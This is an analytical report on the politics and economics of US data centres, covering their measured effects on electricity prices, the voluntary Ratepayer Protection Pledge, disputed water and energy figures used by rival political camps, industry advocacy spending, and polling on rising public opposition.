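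A third study, by researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, covers 385 data centres and 42 utilities from 2020 to 2025. In *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*, Nordqvist (2026) reports that new data centres raised residential prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour, about 4% of the total increase over the period, and industrial prices by $5.40 per megawatt-hour. The researchers found a clear increase from colocation centres, which rent space to other businesses, but not from the big technology companies' own sites.

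*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models 371 announced projects in Texas, totalling 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In its example, residential costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, 68% of it from wholesale prices and the rest from transmission charges. New gas plants near the data centres would reduce the increase to 0.92 cents. The 1.64-cent figure is probably too high as a forecast, because developers rarely build everything they announce.

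| Study | Place and period | Effect on prices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Berkeley Lab and Brattle | US states, 2019–2024 | Smaller rises where demand grew faster |
| Watten and colleagues | US states, 2015–2024 | Residential prices down about 2.4% per doubling of capacity |
| Meeks and colleagues | US utilities, 2010–2024 | Residential prices up 2.1% |
| Harvard and Pennsylvania | 42 US utilities, 2020–2025 | Residential prices up 0.17 cents per kWh |
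| Monitoring Analytics | PJM, first half of 2026 | Wholesale costs up 1.1 cents per kWh |
| Zhou and colleagues | Texas, modelled to 2030 | Residential costs up 1.64 cents per kWh |

Most of these results are compatible. Three of the studies use data that end before mid-2025, when the PJM auctions began to raise capacity charges sharply. Comparisons between states can also miss the effect of a shared market. A data centre in Virginia can raise capacity prices in New Jersey, and comparing the two states will not reveal the cause if prices rise in both.

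The findings of Watten and Meeks are harder to reconcile. One study follows the growth of capacity across a state, and the other follows a data centre's arrival at a utility. New equipment could raise prices at first and save money later as sales grow, but neither study shows that this is why their results differ. Both effects are small compared with the price rises that many households have seen.

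### Gas, storms, old wires and missing power plants

Average US electricity prices rose by 29% between 2019 and 2025. They roughly kept pace with inflation until 2024, but in 2025 residential prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation. Inflation-adjusted prices still fell in 23 states over the whole period.

Rivera Rivota and colleagues collected estimates for several other causes, some of which are larger than any measured effect of data centres.

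| Cause | Place | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wildfire costs | California | About 4 cents per kWh |
| Payments for rooftop solar | California | Up to 2.5 cents per kWh |
| Hurricanes in 2024 | Florida | 1.2 to 3.2 cents per kWh |
| Winter storms in 2024 | Central Maine Power customers | About $20 a month |
| Renewable mandates with solar quotas | Some states | 0.25 cents per kWh on average |

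Natural gas generates 43% of US electricity and often sets the wholesale price, so a jump in gas prices raises electricity bills almost everywhere. Data centres add to demand for gas, but Watten and colleagues estimate that the power plants supplying them burned only about 2% of the gas used in the United States in 2024.

Local networks are another large cost. Utilities' annual investment in the poles and wires that deliver power to homes rose by 160% between 2003 and 2023, to $50.9 billion. Most of the money went on replacing and strengthening old equipment and connecting renewable power, work that utilities would have had to do even if there were no data centres.

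Power plant closures and delays to new projects raise prices by limiting supply. Developers face long waits for gas turbines and shortages of transformers. Tariffs have raised the price of solar panels, and the Trump administration has stalled federal approvals for wind and solar projects. Lahvis and colleagues conclude that obstacles outside the market prevent companies from building plants as quickly as PJM needs them, so high capacity prices may add little supply.

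No one can neatly divide the blame for a shortage between demand and supply. If a region is 5,000 megawatts short, either 5,000 fewer megawatts of data centres or 5,000 more megawatts of power plants would have prevented the price jump. An analyst could truthfully attribute the whole jump to either. The monitor's 46% is an estimate of what customers would have saved without data centres, so closures and delayed projects could still account for more than the other 54%.

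### How the parties assign blame

Republicans in Washington mostly blame rising electricity bills on Democratic states favouring renewable energy and blocking fossil fuels, while Democrats more often blame data centres and utility profits. Levy (2026) reported in *As electricity costs rise* that these positions dominated a House hearing with federal energy regulators in February 2026.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright went further that month, saying that Americans "are not paying higher prices because of data centers". The national studies that end in 2024 give his claim some support, but it is wrong for PJM. The administration's own actions also contradict it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) says that the administration's January intervention in PJM would protect people from price spikes by making technology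 companies pay for the power and infrastructure their data centres need.

The Republican case against renewable policy is partly right. Some state mandates and payments for rooftop solar have raised electricity prices, but large wind and solar farms built for commercial reasons appear to have lowered them. Blocking new ones during a power shortage would probably raise prices.

Democrats have good evidence when they blame data centres for higher capacity prices in PJM, but not when they extend the claim to the whole country. Brookings' *How rising electric rates could affect the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that prices rose in 2025 by 18.9% in Pennsylvania, which is in PJM, and by 16.3% in Rhode Island, which is not. Analysts credited Democratic victories in Virginia and New Jersey in 2025 partly to the candidates' tough stance on data centres. Yet prices in Virginia, which has more data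 centres than any other state, rose at close to the national average rate up to 2024. Tuvel's *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?* (2026) answers "mostly not yet", although the state's customers buy capacity in the same auctions that the monitor studied.

The division is not strictly partisan. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, wants to shield consumers from data centres' electricity costs, and governors of both parties joined the administration in pressing PJM to make technology companies pay for new plants.

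Interest groups are selective too. NetChoice, a technology industry group, cites Watten and colleagues as economic evidence for the promise that data centres will not raise bills. But Watten and colleagues' results stop in 2024, and they warn that shortages of new supply could reverse those results. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *Don't Blame the Data Centers* reports that wholesale prices in three large regional markets outside PJM rose by $3.44 per megawatt-hour in the year after a data centre arrived, which is evidence against its title.

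*AI Should Pull Its Own (Electric) Weight*, from the environmental group NRDC, fits the evidence better. It accepts that data centres are raising wholesale prices now, but argues that regulators could set data centres' rates high enough to lower everyone else's.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

President Trump announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in his State of the Union address on 24 February 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it at the White House on 4 March. According to w.media's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge to include 200 more utilities and DC developers*, the signatories promise to "build, bring, or buy" all the energy their data centres need, and to pay the full cost of that energy and the supporting infrastructure. MLex's *US 'Ratepayer Protection Pledge' seeks to insulate consumers from AI costs* (2026) quotes a broader promise to protect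 consumers from "price hikes due to data center energy and infrastructure requirements".

In July the White House added almost 200 signatories to its data centre power price pledge, including utilities, developers and governors. Guillén (2026), in *Trump expands data center power price pledge*, reported that most Republican governors were signing, while Democratic governors said the White House had not contacted them. *President Trump Unites Industry and State Leaders to Protect American Ratepayers* (White House, 2026) quotes supportive statements from American Electric Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, in which both utilities restate the commitment but neither says what it will charge.

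The Ratepayer Protection Pledge is voluntary. Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*, a law firm's briefing, describes it as an industry commitment in place of new legal requirements. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) states that the pledge carries out national policy and that seven companies accepted its terms, but neither clause sets a penalty for breaking it. Binding obligations have to come from other sources, such as contracts or the special rates some states set for large customers.

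There is little public evidence on whether signatories comply with the pledge. In an opinion article, *The Truth About AI Data Centers*, Energy Department official Walsh (2026) says that the pledge shields Americans from rising costs and that privately funded projects in Ohio, Indiana and Georgia have made power cheaper. Walsh gives no before-and-after bills or prices, and describes the Ohio data centres as still under construction. To check such claims, regulators would need to compare what each signatory pays with what its sites add to the utility's costs.

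The auctions that set PJM's current prices took place before March 2026, so those prices are not evidence that the companies have broken the pledge. They do show why the two versions of the promise differ. A company that buys power from an existing plant at full price has kept the promise to "build, bring, or buy", but if supply is short, its purchase still raises the price for everyone else, as in the example where data centres paid $750,000 a day and other customers paid $10 million more.

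A new plant would avoid much of that increase but would take years to build. The energy researcher Abe Silverman told Levy that technology companies can "simply outbid grandma for power in the short run".

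## How political groups use the figures

A high forecast of data centres' electricity use helps both a government that wants to keep coal plants open and a senator who wants to stop new data centres. The Trump administration uses high figures for electricity demand and low ones for water. The size of a figure is therefore a poor guide to who is using it.

| Camp | What it wants | Figures it tends to use |
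| --- | --- | --- |
| Trump administration | More gas and coal power, faster permits | High electricity demand, low water use |
| AI companies and their political committees | Permission to build | Efficiency, jobs and tax revenue |
| Democrats who want a moratorium | A national pause | High forecasts for electricity and water |
| Democrats who want growth with conditions | Data centres that pay their own costs | Household bills and tax breaks |
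| Republicans hostile to large technology firms | Protection for households and towns | Household bills |
| Environmental groups | A pause, or clean power for new sites | National totals for water and emissions |
| Writers who think the footprint is exaggerated | Less worry, and in some cases faster building | Figures per prompt and national shares |

### One forecast, for coal and for a ban

In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to assess whether the grid would have enough power plants. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Resource Adequacy Report* (2025) followed in July and warned that the risk of outages could be 100 times higher in 2030. It measured that risk by the number of hours a year in which demand exceeds supply, which Utility Dive reported would rise from 8.1 to 817.7. In that scenario, companies close 104 gigawatts of firm plants, which can run in any weather,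 and build 209 gigawatts of new plants, of which only 22 gigawatts are firm. In a fact sheet, the U.S. Department of Energy (2025) blamed a "radical green agenda" for the closures and for too much reliance on wind and solar.

The report assumes that data centres will add 50 gigawatts of demand by 2030. The department calls this a midpoint of forecasts that run from 35 to 108 gigawatts, though the halfway point is about 72. The assumption has proved close to Berkeley Lab's current forecast, although critics described the report's demand figures as extreme. Berkeley Lab expects data centres to use 649 TWh in 2030, compared with 192 in 2024, which is an increase of 52 gigawatts in average demand.

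The other assumptions are weaker. GridLab, a non-profit that analyses the power grid, points out that the report adds 51 gigawatts of demand from other customers. That brings total growth to 15%, compared with 6% in the high-growth case of the EIA, the government's own statistics agency. GridLab also objects that the model adds no new power plants after 2026. That assumption already looks wrong, because the EIA now expects solar generation alone to grow by 18% in 2027.

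Kent Chandler, a former Kentucky utility regulator now at the free-market R Street Institute, called the assumptions "near-extreme" in an interview with Utility Dive. He added that the model seems to leave out the chance of many gas and coal plants failing at once, as they did when pipelines and coal piles froze in a 2022 winter storm. Wilson Ricks, an energy modeller at Princeton, made a similar criticism in Canary Media's *Critics fear Trump will use flawed DOE report to push pro-coal agenda*.

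The department also has support from NERC, the body that oversees grid reliability. NERC's *Statement on DOE Resource Adequacy Report* (2025) finds that the report "largely parallels" its own methods and conclusions, apart from some important differences in data and assumptions. The general warning is therefore well founded, but the factor of 100 depends on the assumption that almost no new power plants are added to the grid.

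The report's results also show that keeping old coal plants open would not be enough to meet the department's standard of 2.4 hours a year. Cancelling every plant closure would remove about two thirds of the projected shortage, but the risk would still rise 34-fold, to about 275 hours a year. Slower growth in demand would also reduce the shortage, so supporters of a moratorium could cite the same model.

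The department has used emergency powers to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan running past its planned closure in 2025. It issued the first order that May, two months before it published the grid report. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled 3–0 that the department had exceeded its authority (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*). The judges said the department's reading of "emergency" would "threaten the stability of the energy market" (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

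The department issued a seventh order on 13 November anyway. The plant's owner says it has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant online*). Grid Strategies, a consultancy, estimated in 2025 that a general policy of keeping uneconomic fossil fuel plants open could cost customers $3.1 billion a year by 2028. In 1999 the case for coal rested on an inflated estimate of computers' electricity use. This time the data centre forecast is reasonable, but rising demand is weak evidence of an emergency at a particular plant.

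### The figure of 18.5 million households

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill for a national moratorium on data centres. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, campaigns for the bill and supplies some of the figures used to support it. In its petition *Representative Pallone*, the group thanks the senior Democrat on the House energy committee for supporting a halt until data centres no longer harm the country's "air, water, and power bills".

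Food & Water Watch's *A No Brainer* (2025) forecasts that AI in the United States could need 720 billion gallons of water a year for cooling by 2028, enough for the indoor needs of 18.5 million households. The electricity forecast behind this figure comes from Berkeley Lab's 2024 report, which the Department of Energy also used when it chose its 50 gigawatts, so the same report helped support arguments for both more coal power and a ban.

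Food & Water Watch estimated that AI would use 720 billion gallons of water in 2028 by multiplying 300 TWh of electricity by 2.4 gallons (about 9 litres) per kilowatt-hour. That rate comes from Li and colleagues' bottle-of-water study, which gives it for a large data centre during an Arizona summer. The study's US average for cooling is 0.55 litres per kilowatt-hour, which would bring the total down to about 44 billion gallons, or the indoor use of 1.1 million households. The 720 billion figure is not believable, because the Water Foundation cites a projection of 60 to 110 billion gallons for all US data centres in 2030.

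The original report included the words "as much as" and "indoor", but Food & Water Watch's *Congress*, a form letter for supporters to send to their representatives, says that AI "could consume more water than 18.5 million households". This wording turns an upper limit into an amount AI might exceed, and compares AI's water use with all household use, not just indoor use. A later report from the group applies the figure to all data centres, according to News From The States.

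*A No Brainer* also says that ChatGPT uses "over half a million kilowatts" of electricity a day, as much as 180,000 US households. The unit should be kilowatt-hours, and an average home uses about 30 of those a day, so the correct number of households is roughly 17,000. But the report's main electricity comparison, 300 TWh for 28 million households, is accurate.

Groups can argue for a moratorium without inflating the figures. The Water Foundation's estimate of data centres' direct water use is small for a national total, yet the foundation recommends moratoria as one way to give communities time to study projects and write rules. Its argument depends on where the water comes from and who pays for new pipes.

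### Two lists of claims

Walsh set out to separate fact from fiction in *The Truth About AI Data Centers*, a July 2026 opinion article for the Department of Energy. The Aula Fellowship, a group that wants more people to take part in debates about AI, lists twelve statements by defenders of data centres in its reference sheet *Climate Claims in Data Center Politics* and replies briefly to each.

Walsh writes that closed-loop cooling systems "operate independently of drought conditions or water restrictions". This is nearly true for sites whose outdoor equipment also cools without evaporating water, but false for the many sites whose closed loops pass their heat to cooling towers. The Indiana campus that has 8 million gallons of water a day reserved for hot weather also uses a closed loop.

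Walsh also says that an Indiana data centre paid for power lines that lowered electricity costs nearby "by improving efficiency and reducing outage risk". Fewer outages help customers, but they don't reduce the price per kilowatt-hour, and he gives no figures to show a saving.

Walsh's third claim is that these projects make the grid more reliable. A year earlier, when it wanted to keep power plants open, the same department had counted data centres among the main reasons for a hundredfold rise in the risk of outages. It stressed the benefits to the grid when it wanted the public to accept data centres. Both claims could be true if every new data centre came with its own power plant, but the pledge Walsh cites also lets companies buy power from existing plants.

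The Aula sheet correctly answers the claim that evaporated water "rains back down" by explaining that the water leaves the local watershed and falls elsewhere. A town that depends on one river or aquifer loses that water.

The sheet objects that closed loops save water by using more "dirty power" and that the water "eventually gets dumped". The first objection is partly right, because dry cooling usually needs more electricity, but how dirty that electricity is depends on the grid. The second hardly matters, because the loop holds so little water.

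The sheet also disputes the claim that nuclear power is clean, on the grounds that its fuel cycle causes fossil fuel emissions. It does, but the emissions are small. In its 2014 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave nuclear power median life-cycle emissions of 12 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, about the same as wind and far below the 490 for gas. A reader of the sheet could easily conclude that nuclear power and gas have comparable emissions.

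### The case that the footprint is small

In *The Data Center Water Use Hoax*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, Mahmood (2026) argues that worry about water is unfounded and that Congress should exempt important data centres from many permits. His main figure is sound. He puts the water consumption of all US data centres at 200 to 580 million gallons a day, at most 0.44% of the 132 billion that the country consumes. The range favours his opponents' case, because it must include water used at power plants.

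Two of his other statements are less reliable. He writes that water pumped in to cool chips goes back to the municipal supply and so does not count as consumption, though he adds that some evaporates. For data centres on public water systems, about three quarters evaporates. He also says there is "not a single instance" of AI infrastructure raising water prices in the United States. Nobody seems to have proved such a case, but there is also no public calculation of how much data centres contributed to the planned rise in water rates in Newton County, Georgia. Han and colleagues value the new water capacity that US data centres may need by 2030 at about $10 billion, or up to $58 billion if computing grows quickly. Whether households pay for any of it depends on local contracts.

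Mahmood compares data centres in Maricopa County, Arizona, which he expected to use 900 million gallons of water in 2025, with golf courses there, which use 29 billion. He gives the data centres' share as 0.12% of "the country's water use", but the figure only makes sense for the county. The error makes data centres appear to use about 60 times as much water as they do, which weakens his own argument, so it was presumably an honest mistake.

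Much of this material comes from Andy Masley, who usually makes a narrower argument about personal use of chatbots. In their interview, Bateman and Masley compare a prompt to running a microwave for a few seconds, and a whole conversation to perhaps a minute. If anything, this overstates the electricity used by short text exchanges. At 0.3 watt-hours, a reply uses as much electricity as a 1,000-watt microwave does in about one second, so a minute of microwaving would equal 55 replies. But the comparison is too low for a coding agent that reads a million tokens, which could use as much as the microwave does in 20 minutes.

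Mahmood uses low water figures to argue for faster permits, and the grid report uses high electricity figures to argue for rapid reform of the power supply. The two positions are consistent, because data centres can use a lot of electricity and little water. But someone who read only Mahmood would get a very different impression of AI's footprint from someone who read only the grid report.

### The industry's campaign

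AI companies and their investors have been paying for a public campaign since at least 2024. Moore (2026), in *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*, reports that the Data Center Coalition, the largest trade association in the field, has set up advocacy groups in eight states under names that do not mention data centres, such as Virginia Connects and Connected Georgia. The groups' advertisements in five states have had nearly 54 million views on YouTube. That total may include repeat views by the same people, and it is not evidence that the advertisements changed anyone's mind.

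The other effort is Build American AI, a non-profit with ties to the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It doesn't legally have to name its donors. At the end of August 2026 it said it had $50 million, and Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that its data centre campaign would begin in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. According to Moore, it had earlier spent more than half a million dollars to acquire a list of followers. An allied committee, Leading the Future, had spent more than $28 million on congressional races, but it chose candidates for their views on AI regulation in general, so that sum is a poor measure of spending on data centres.

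The campaign relies mostly on jobs, taxes and efficiency. In Axios' *Let data reign* (2026), the investor Gavin Baker makes a six-part case for data centres, arguing in part that newer ones can use much less fresh water. That is true of individual buildings with dry cooling, but the industry's total water use is projected to at least triple by 2030.

Trump has been blunter than the companies. TechRadar reports that he warned that places rejecting data centres would end up "backwards and poor". He has also admitted that the industry could use help with public relations.

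### What candidates put in their advertisements

Candidates of both parties ignored that advice. NPR's September 2026 analysis, carried in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026), found that campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million since January on advertisements that mention data centres. Just over $22 million of this supported Republicans and just over $21 million supported Democrats. The spending total includes the full cost of each advertisement, even if it mentions data centres for only a few seconds. The number of these advertisements grew from a handful in January to about 164 in August.

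Messages supporting Democratic and Republican candidates were very similar. In Wisconsin, a group supporting the Democrat David Crowley for governor promised that he would "stop AI data centers from making your energy bills skyrocket". In Florida, a committee spent over $2.5 million on an advertisement in which the Republican Byron Donalds promised to protect families from data centres that "jack up utility rates".

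The equal spending totals make it look as if Republicans have taken up the issue more widely than they have. Democrats ran 127 of the advertisements and Republicans 67, and more than half of the Republican money went to Georgia. There, in the most expensive race, six of nine advertisements attacked Burt Jones, who lost the Republican primary for governor. The published shares imply that, outside Georgia, Republicans spent at most about $11 million and Democrats at least $18 million.

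Most of the quoted advertisements contain no checkable figure. An exception, from supporters of Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Ohio, accuses his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, of causing electric bills "to spike by thousands of dollars". Ohio is in PJM's market, where the monitor's estimate for a household is about $11 a month, or $133 a year. The claim might be true of a large business, but it is wrong for households, since even $2,000 would be about 15 times the yearly estimate.

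Some Republicans who distrust large technology firms make the same kind of error. Putterman (2026), in *Fact-checking Florida governor candidate James Fishback on AI data center water, energy*, checked claims by a Republican critic of data centres. She found that large data centres were driving up electric bills, but found no public data to support increases of 30 or 40%. Hurricane costs in 2024 added more to Florida bills than most measured effects of data centres anywhere. Josh Hawley, another Republican who distrusts these firms, has instead asked for better data in a letter with Elizabeth Warren.

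Many Democrats would accept data centres with conditions. Fortune (2026) reported that Aaron Ford, a Democrat running for governor of Nevada, said in August that he would stop new state tax breaks, which he put at $200 million, and audit existing projects. He also promised that data centres would pay for their electricity and not deplete the state's water. The condition on water may be easy to meet in some places. At a site in Henderson, near Las Vegas, peak water use is about 0.2% of what the local utility can deliver, though this is only one site in the state.

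Politicians' positions have moved with public opinion. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, called his state "the epicenter of AI development" in November 2025. By the following August he was promising to remove its sales tax exemption for data centres. Jon Husted promoted data centres as Ohio's lieutenant governor and has since proposed a law to protect customers from higher rates. He told an interviewer that this was "not really a shift".

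### Claims that China is behind the opposition

In May 2026 Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, said that some of the opposition came from "foreign-sourced dark money". Gavin Baker suggested that the Chinese Communist Party might be funding a campaign. The investor Kevin O'Leary named two organisations in Utah and said they were "cells" working for the Chinese government. He was backing a data centre in the state that was originally planned at about twice the size of Manhattan.

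O'Leary claimed that one of the two organizations, Alliance for a Better Utah, had received millions from China. NPR's Geoff Brumfiel (2026), in *The theory taking the rich by storm*, found that its revenue was about $200,000 in 2024, in line with its previous decade. The other organization, a consultancy that works for Democratic candidates, said that nobody paid it for its posts about the project. O'Leary did not answer NPR's requests for comment.

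One covert operation has been documented. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) reports that the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to a private Chinese firm working for provincial governments. The operators posed as Americans on social media and posted comments and cartoons blaming data centres for rising prices in electricity capacity auctions, with links to genuine news stories.

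OpenAI found no sign that the operation had succeeded. The company needs data centres and would gain if the public saw people who oppose them as foreign agents, so this finding goes against its interest and deserves some weight. The operators' false identities were a good reason to ban their accounts, but their central message was largely correct for PJM, where data centres did raise capacity prices.

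In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, published in August, Masley (2026) reviewed the main reports alleging foreign influence and judged the evidence weak. He accepts that a billionaire aligned with the Chinese government funds networks of fringe left-wing groups in the United States. In one or two places, such groups joined many angry residents in blocking a data centre. He thinks local opposition is far larger than the activity of these groups. Masley describes himself as pro-market and regularly defends AI against environmental criticism, so he had no obvious reason to protect the protesters.

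The theory that China is fueling resistance to U.S. data centers still reached Congress. In June, Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House energy committee, asked the FBI director and two of Trump's science advisers for a briefing on Chinese influence. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reported that people in the AI industry acknowledged that China was not the only cause. In November, Guthrie still opposed a pause, according to Patteson and Merino (2026), in *Daily on Energy*.

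### Britain and the Netherlands

Data centres have supporters on both the left and the right. In Britain, the centre-left Labour government classed them as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, two months after it took office. In January 2025 it announced "AI growth zones", where projects would get faster planning decisions and better access to power. Few senior Democrats in the United States promote data centres so openly, and the British policy is closer to Trump's than to Sanders's.

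In February 2022, before ChatGPT existed, a Dutch coalition government led by a centre-right, pro-business party announced a nine-month pause on most new giant data centres. Meta wanted to build one in the small municipality of Zeewolde. In March, a local party that opposed the project won the most council seats, and Meta later dropped its plan. Much of the argument was about farmland and about whether a foreign company should take so much of the country's wind power.

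Food & Water Watch cites Dutch reporting that a Microsoft data centre used over 22 million gallons of water in 2021, more than four times what the company and the municipality had told residents to expect. That is about 60,000 gallons a day, which is modest for a large data centre and less than 5% of what Google takes in The Dalles. But the underestimate gave residents good reason to distrust later estimates.

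## What the public believes and how far party explains it

Americans of both parties turned against nearby data centres during 2026. A September 2025 poll by Heatmap, an energy news site, found the public evenly split on them, with 44% in favour, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). By August 2026, opponents outnumbered supporters by 43 percentage points among Republicans and by 75 among Democrats, TechRadar reported.

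### The rise in opposition

In polls for the news outlet POLITICO, the London polling company Public First has repeatedly asked Americans whether they would support a data centre within three miles of their home. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reported that supporters led by 37% to 28% in January. By July, opponents led by 41% to 24%, according to BTW Media. POLITICO's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026) put opposition at 50%.

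Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) shows a similar rise, of 12 points in four months. Opposition among voters rose more slowly between Rasmussen Reports' *Data Centers* (2026), from June, and its *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, from November.

Comparisons between pollsters are much less reliable. Gallup's *Americans oppose AI data centers in their area* (2026) found 71% opposed in March, while Annenberg found 49% the same month. Gallup mentioned AI in its question and offered four answers, all for or against. Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed a data centre, and a quarter did so in the summer. The University of Virginia National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) used almost the same wording as Gallup in June and found 65% opposed. No single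 pollster measured the collapse in support that a reporter would find by comparing POLITICO's 28% for January with Gallup's 71% for March.

| Poll | Date in 2026 and sample | Site named in the question | Oppose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plautz and Marshall | 16–19 January, 2,093 adults | Within three miles of home | 28% |
| BTW Media | July | Within three miles of home | 41% |
| POLITICO | October | Within three miles of home | 50% |
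| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March | In their area | 49% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July, 1,320 adult citizens | In their area | 61% |
| Gallup | 2–18 March, 1,000 adults | In their area, to support AI | 71% |
| UVA National Security Institute | June, over 3,200 adults | In their local area, to support AI | 65% |
| Rasmussen Reports | 21–23 June, 1,129 likely voters | In their community | 52% |
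| Rasmussen Reports | November, voters | Local | 57% |

### The size of the party gap

Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, surveyed 8,512 adults from 20 to 26 January for *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (2026). It asked whether data centres were mostly good or mostly bad for five things. Counting independents with the party they lean towards, 44% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans said data centres were mostly bad for home energy costs, and 50% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans said they were mostly bad for the environment.

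Very few people in either party thought data centres were good for energy costs. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say the effect was neither good nor bad, or that they weren't sure, so the parties disagree mainly about whether there is any harm. Democrats also disagree among themselves. 57% of liberal Democrats said the effect on energy costs was mostly bad, compared with 35% of moderate and conservative Democrats, who were two points away from Republicans. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) shows that opinion had worsened by September, though many people were still unsure.

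The party gap is wider on whether to build data centres. In POLITICO's July poll, 53% of people who voted for Kamala Harris, the 2024 Democratic presidential candidate, opposed a data centre within three miles of home, compared with 33% of Trump voters. In January the figures were 33% and 26%, so the gap grew from 7 points to 20. Long and Blaeser (2026), in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*, describe attitudes as increasingly polarised. Opposition did become more polarised, but the gap in support grew only from 9 points to 12, because Trump voters' support also fell, from 45% to 34%.

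A partisan gap that opens after party leaders take sides is a sign of politicization, and candidates' advertisements about data centres multiplied in the same months. But some politicians changed their positions after voters did, so the leaders may have been following voters. A large gap also existed before the campaign began. In December 2025, 47% of Republican-leaning voters and 24% of Democratic-leaning voters supported local data centre construction, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026).

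News reports can make Republicans look friendlier to data centres than they are. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Gallup found a "not in my backyard" attitude among 56% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans. Those shares are too low to fit total opposition of 71%, so they almost certainly include only people who were strongly opposed.

Republicans are also divided. By February some had broken with Trump over data centres, according to a POLITICO story reposted by Viral Trends Report (2026). Supporters of his "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement are somewhat friendlier to data centres than other Republicans, but by October more MAGA supporters opposed a nearby site than supported one.

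Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC poll in which 29% of MAGA supporters would support a data centre within 10 miles of home and 40% would oppose one. Support was 24% among all Republicans, including MAGA supporters, so it must have been lower than that among the rest of the party. Among Democrats it was 4%. Nearly 55% of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulation, so support for AI development was more common among them than support for a nearby data centre.

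### Age, place and the use of AI

Some other differences between groups are as large as the party gap.

| Groups | Question | Shares | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats, Republicans | Mostly bad for the environment (Pew) | 50%, 31% | 19 |
| Under 30, 65 and over | Mostly bad for the environment (Pew) | 54%, 26% | 28 |
| Heard a lot about data centres, heard a little | Mostly bad for home energy costs (Pew) | 67%, 42% | 25 |
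| Democrats, Republicans | Oppose one in their area (Annenberg) | 69%, 54% | 15 |
| Under 30, 65 and over | Oppose one in their area (Annenberg) | 70%, 57% | 13 |
| Never use AI, use it heavily | Oppose one in their area (Annenberg) | 64%, 60% | 4 |
| Trump voters, Harris voters | Support one within three miles (POLITICO, January) | 45%, 36% | 9 |
| Live within a mile of one, live 20 miles or more away | Support building one (POLITICO, January) | 53%, 31% | 22 |

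Young adults are more likely to be Democrats, and these published figures don't separate age from party. The age pattern also appears within Pennsylvania, where 83% of likely voters under 30 opposed data centres, and the share fell with age but stayed above half in every group (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

People who already live near a data centre are more willing to accept another, the opposite of what one would expect if living near one were the main source of opposition. Neighbours may find data centres less troublesome than they feared. But Plautz and Marshall suggest that city residents are more used to them, and developers may also choose places where people object less.

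Region seems to matter little. Clark and Halsey (2026) found similar opposition to AI data centers in California, New York, Texas and Florida in a December 2025 survey of 2,247 registered voters (*AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*). Rural voters are a better test of party loyalty, because they have been moving towards the Republicans. In Heatmap's August figures, their opposition exceeded their support by 63 points, a margin 20 points larger than among Republicans as a whole. In November's local ballots, data center restrictions passed in both Trump-voting and Harris-voting towns, according to *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026).

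The evidence is mixed on whether people who use AI are more supportive of local data centres. Clark and Halsey found that moderate and heavy users were 20% more supportive. In the Annenberg survey, heavy users objected to a data centre in their own area about as often as people who never used AI, even though they were much less pessimistic about what AI will do to the country.

### Harvard's poll on community life

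*On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, examines which expected effects matter most. YouGov polled 1,000 Americans for the institute in November 2025, asking how they expected a large local facility to affect quality of life, economic growth, long-term jobs, pollution and electricity prices. Respondents also gave their views on having a data centre, a petrochemical plant, a car factory or a large warehouse nearby.

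Data centres averaged 0.51 on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), above petrochemical plants (0.37) but below car factories (0.57) and warehouses (0.61). Two thirds of respondents expected a data centre to raise electricity prices and 58% expected more pollution, but nearly two thirds also expected long-term jobs.

Stephen Ansolabehere, the political scientist who designed the survey, compared these beliefs with support for a data centre. People who expected lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than those who expected higher prices. That difference fell by about half when he controlled for the other four beliefs. The institute says quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor, but Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) says it was twice as important as electricity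 prices.

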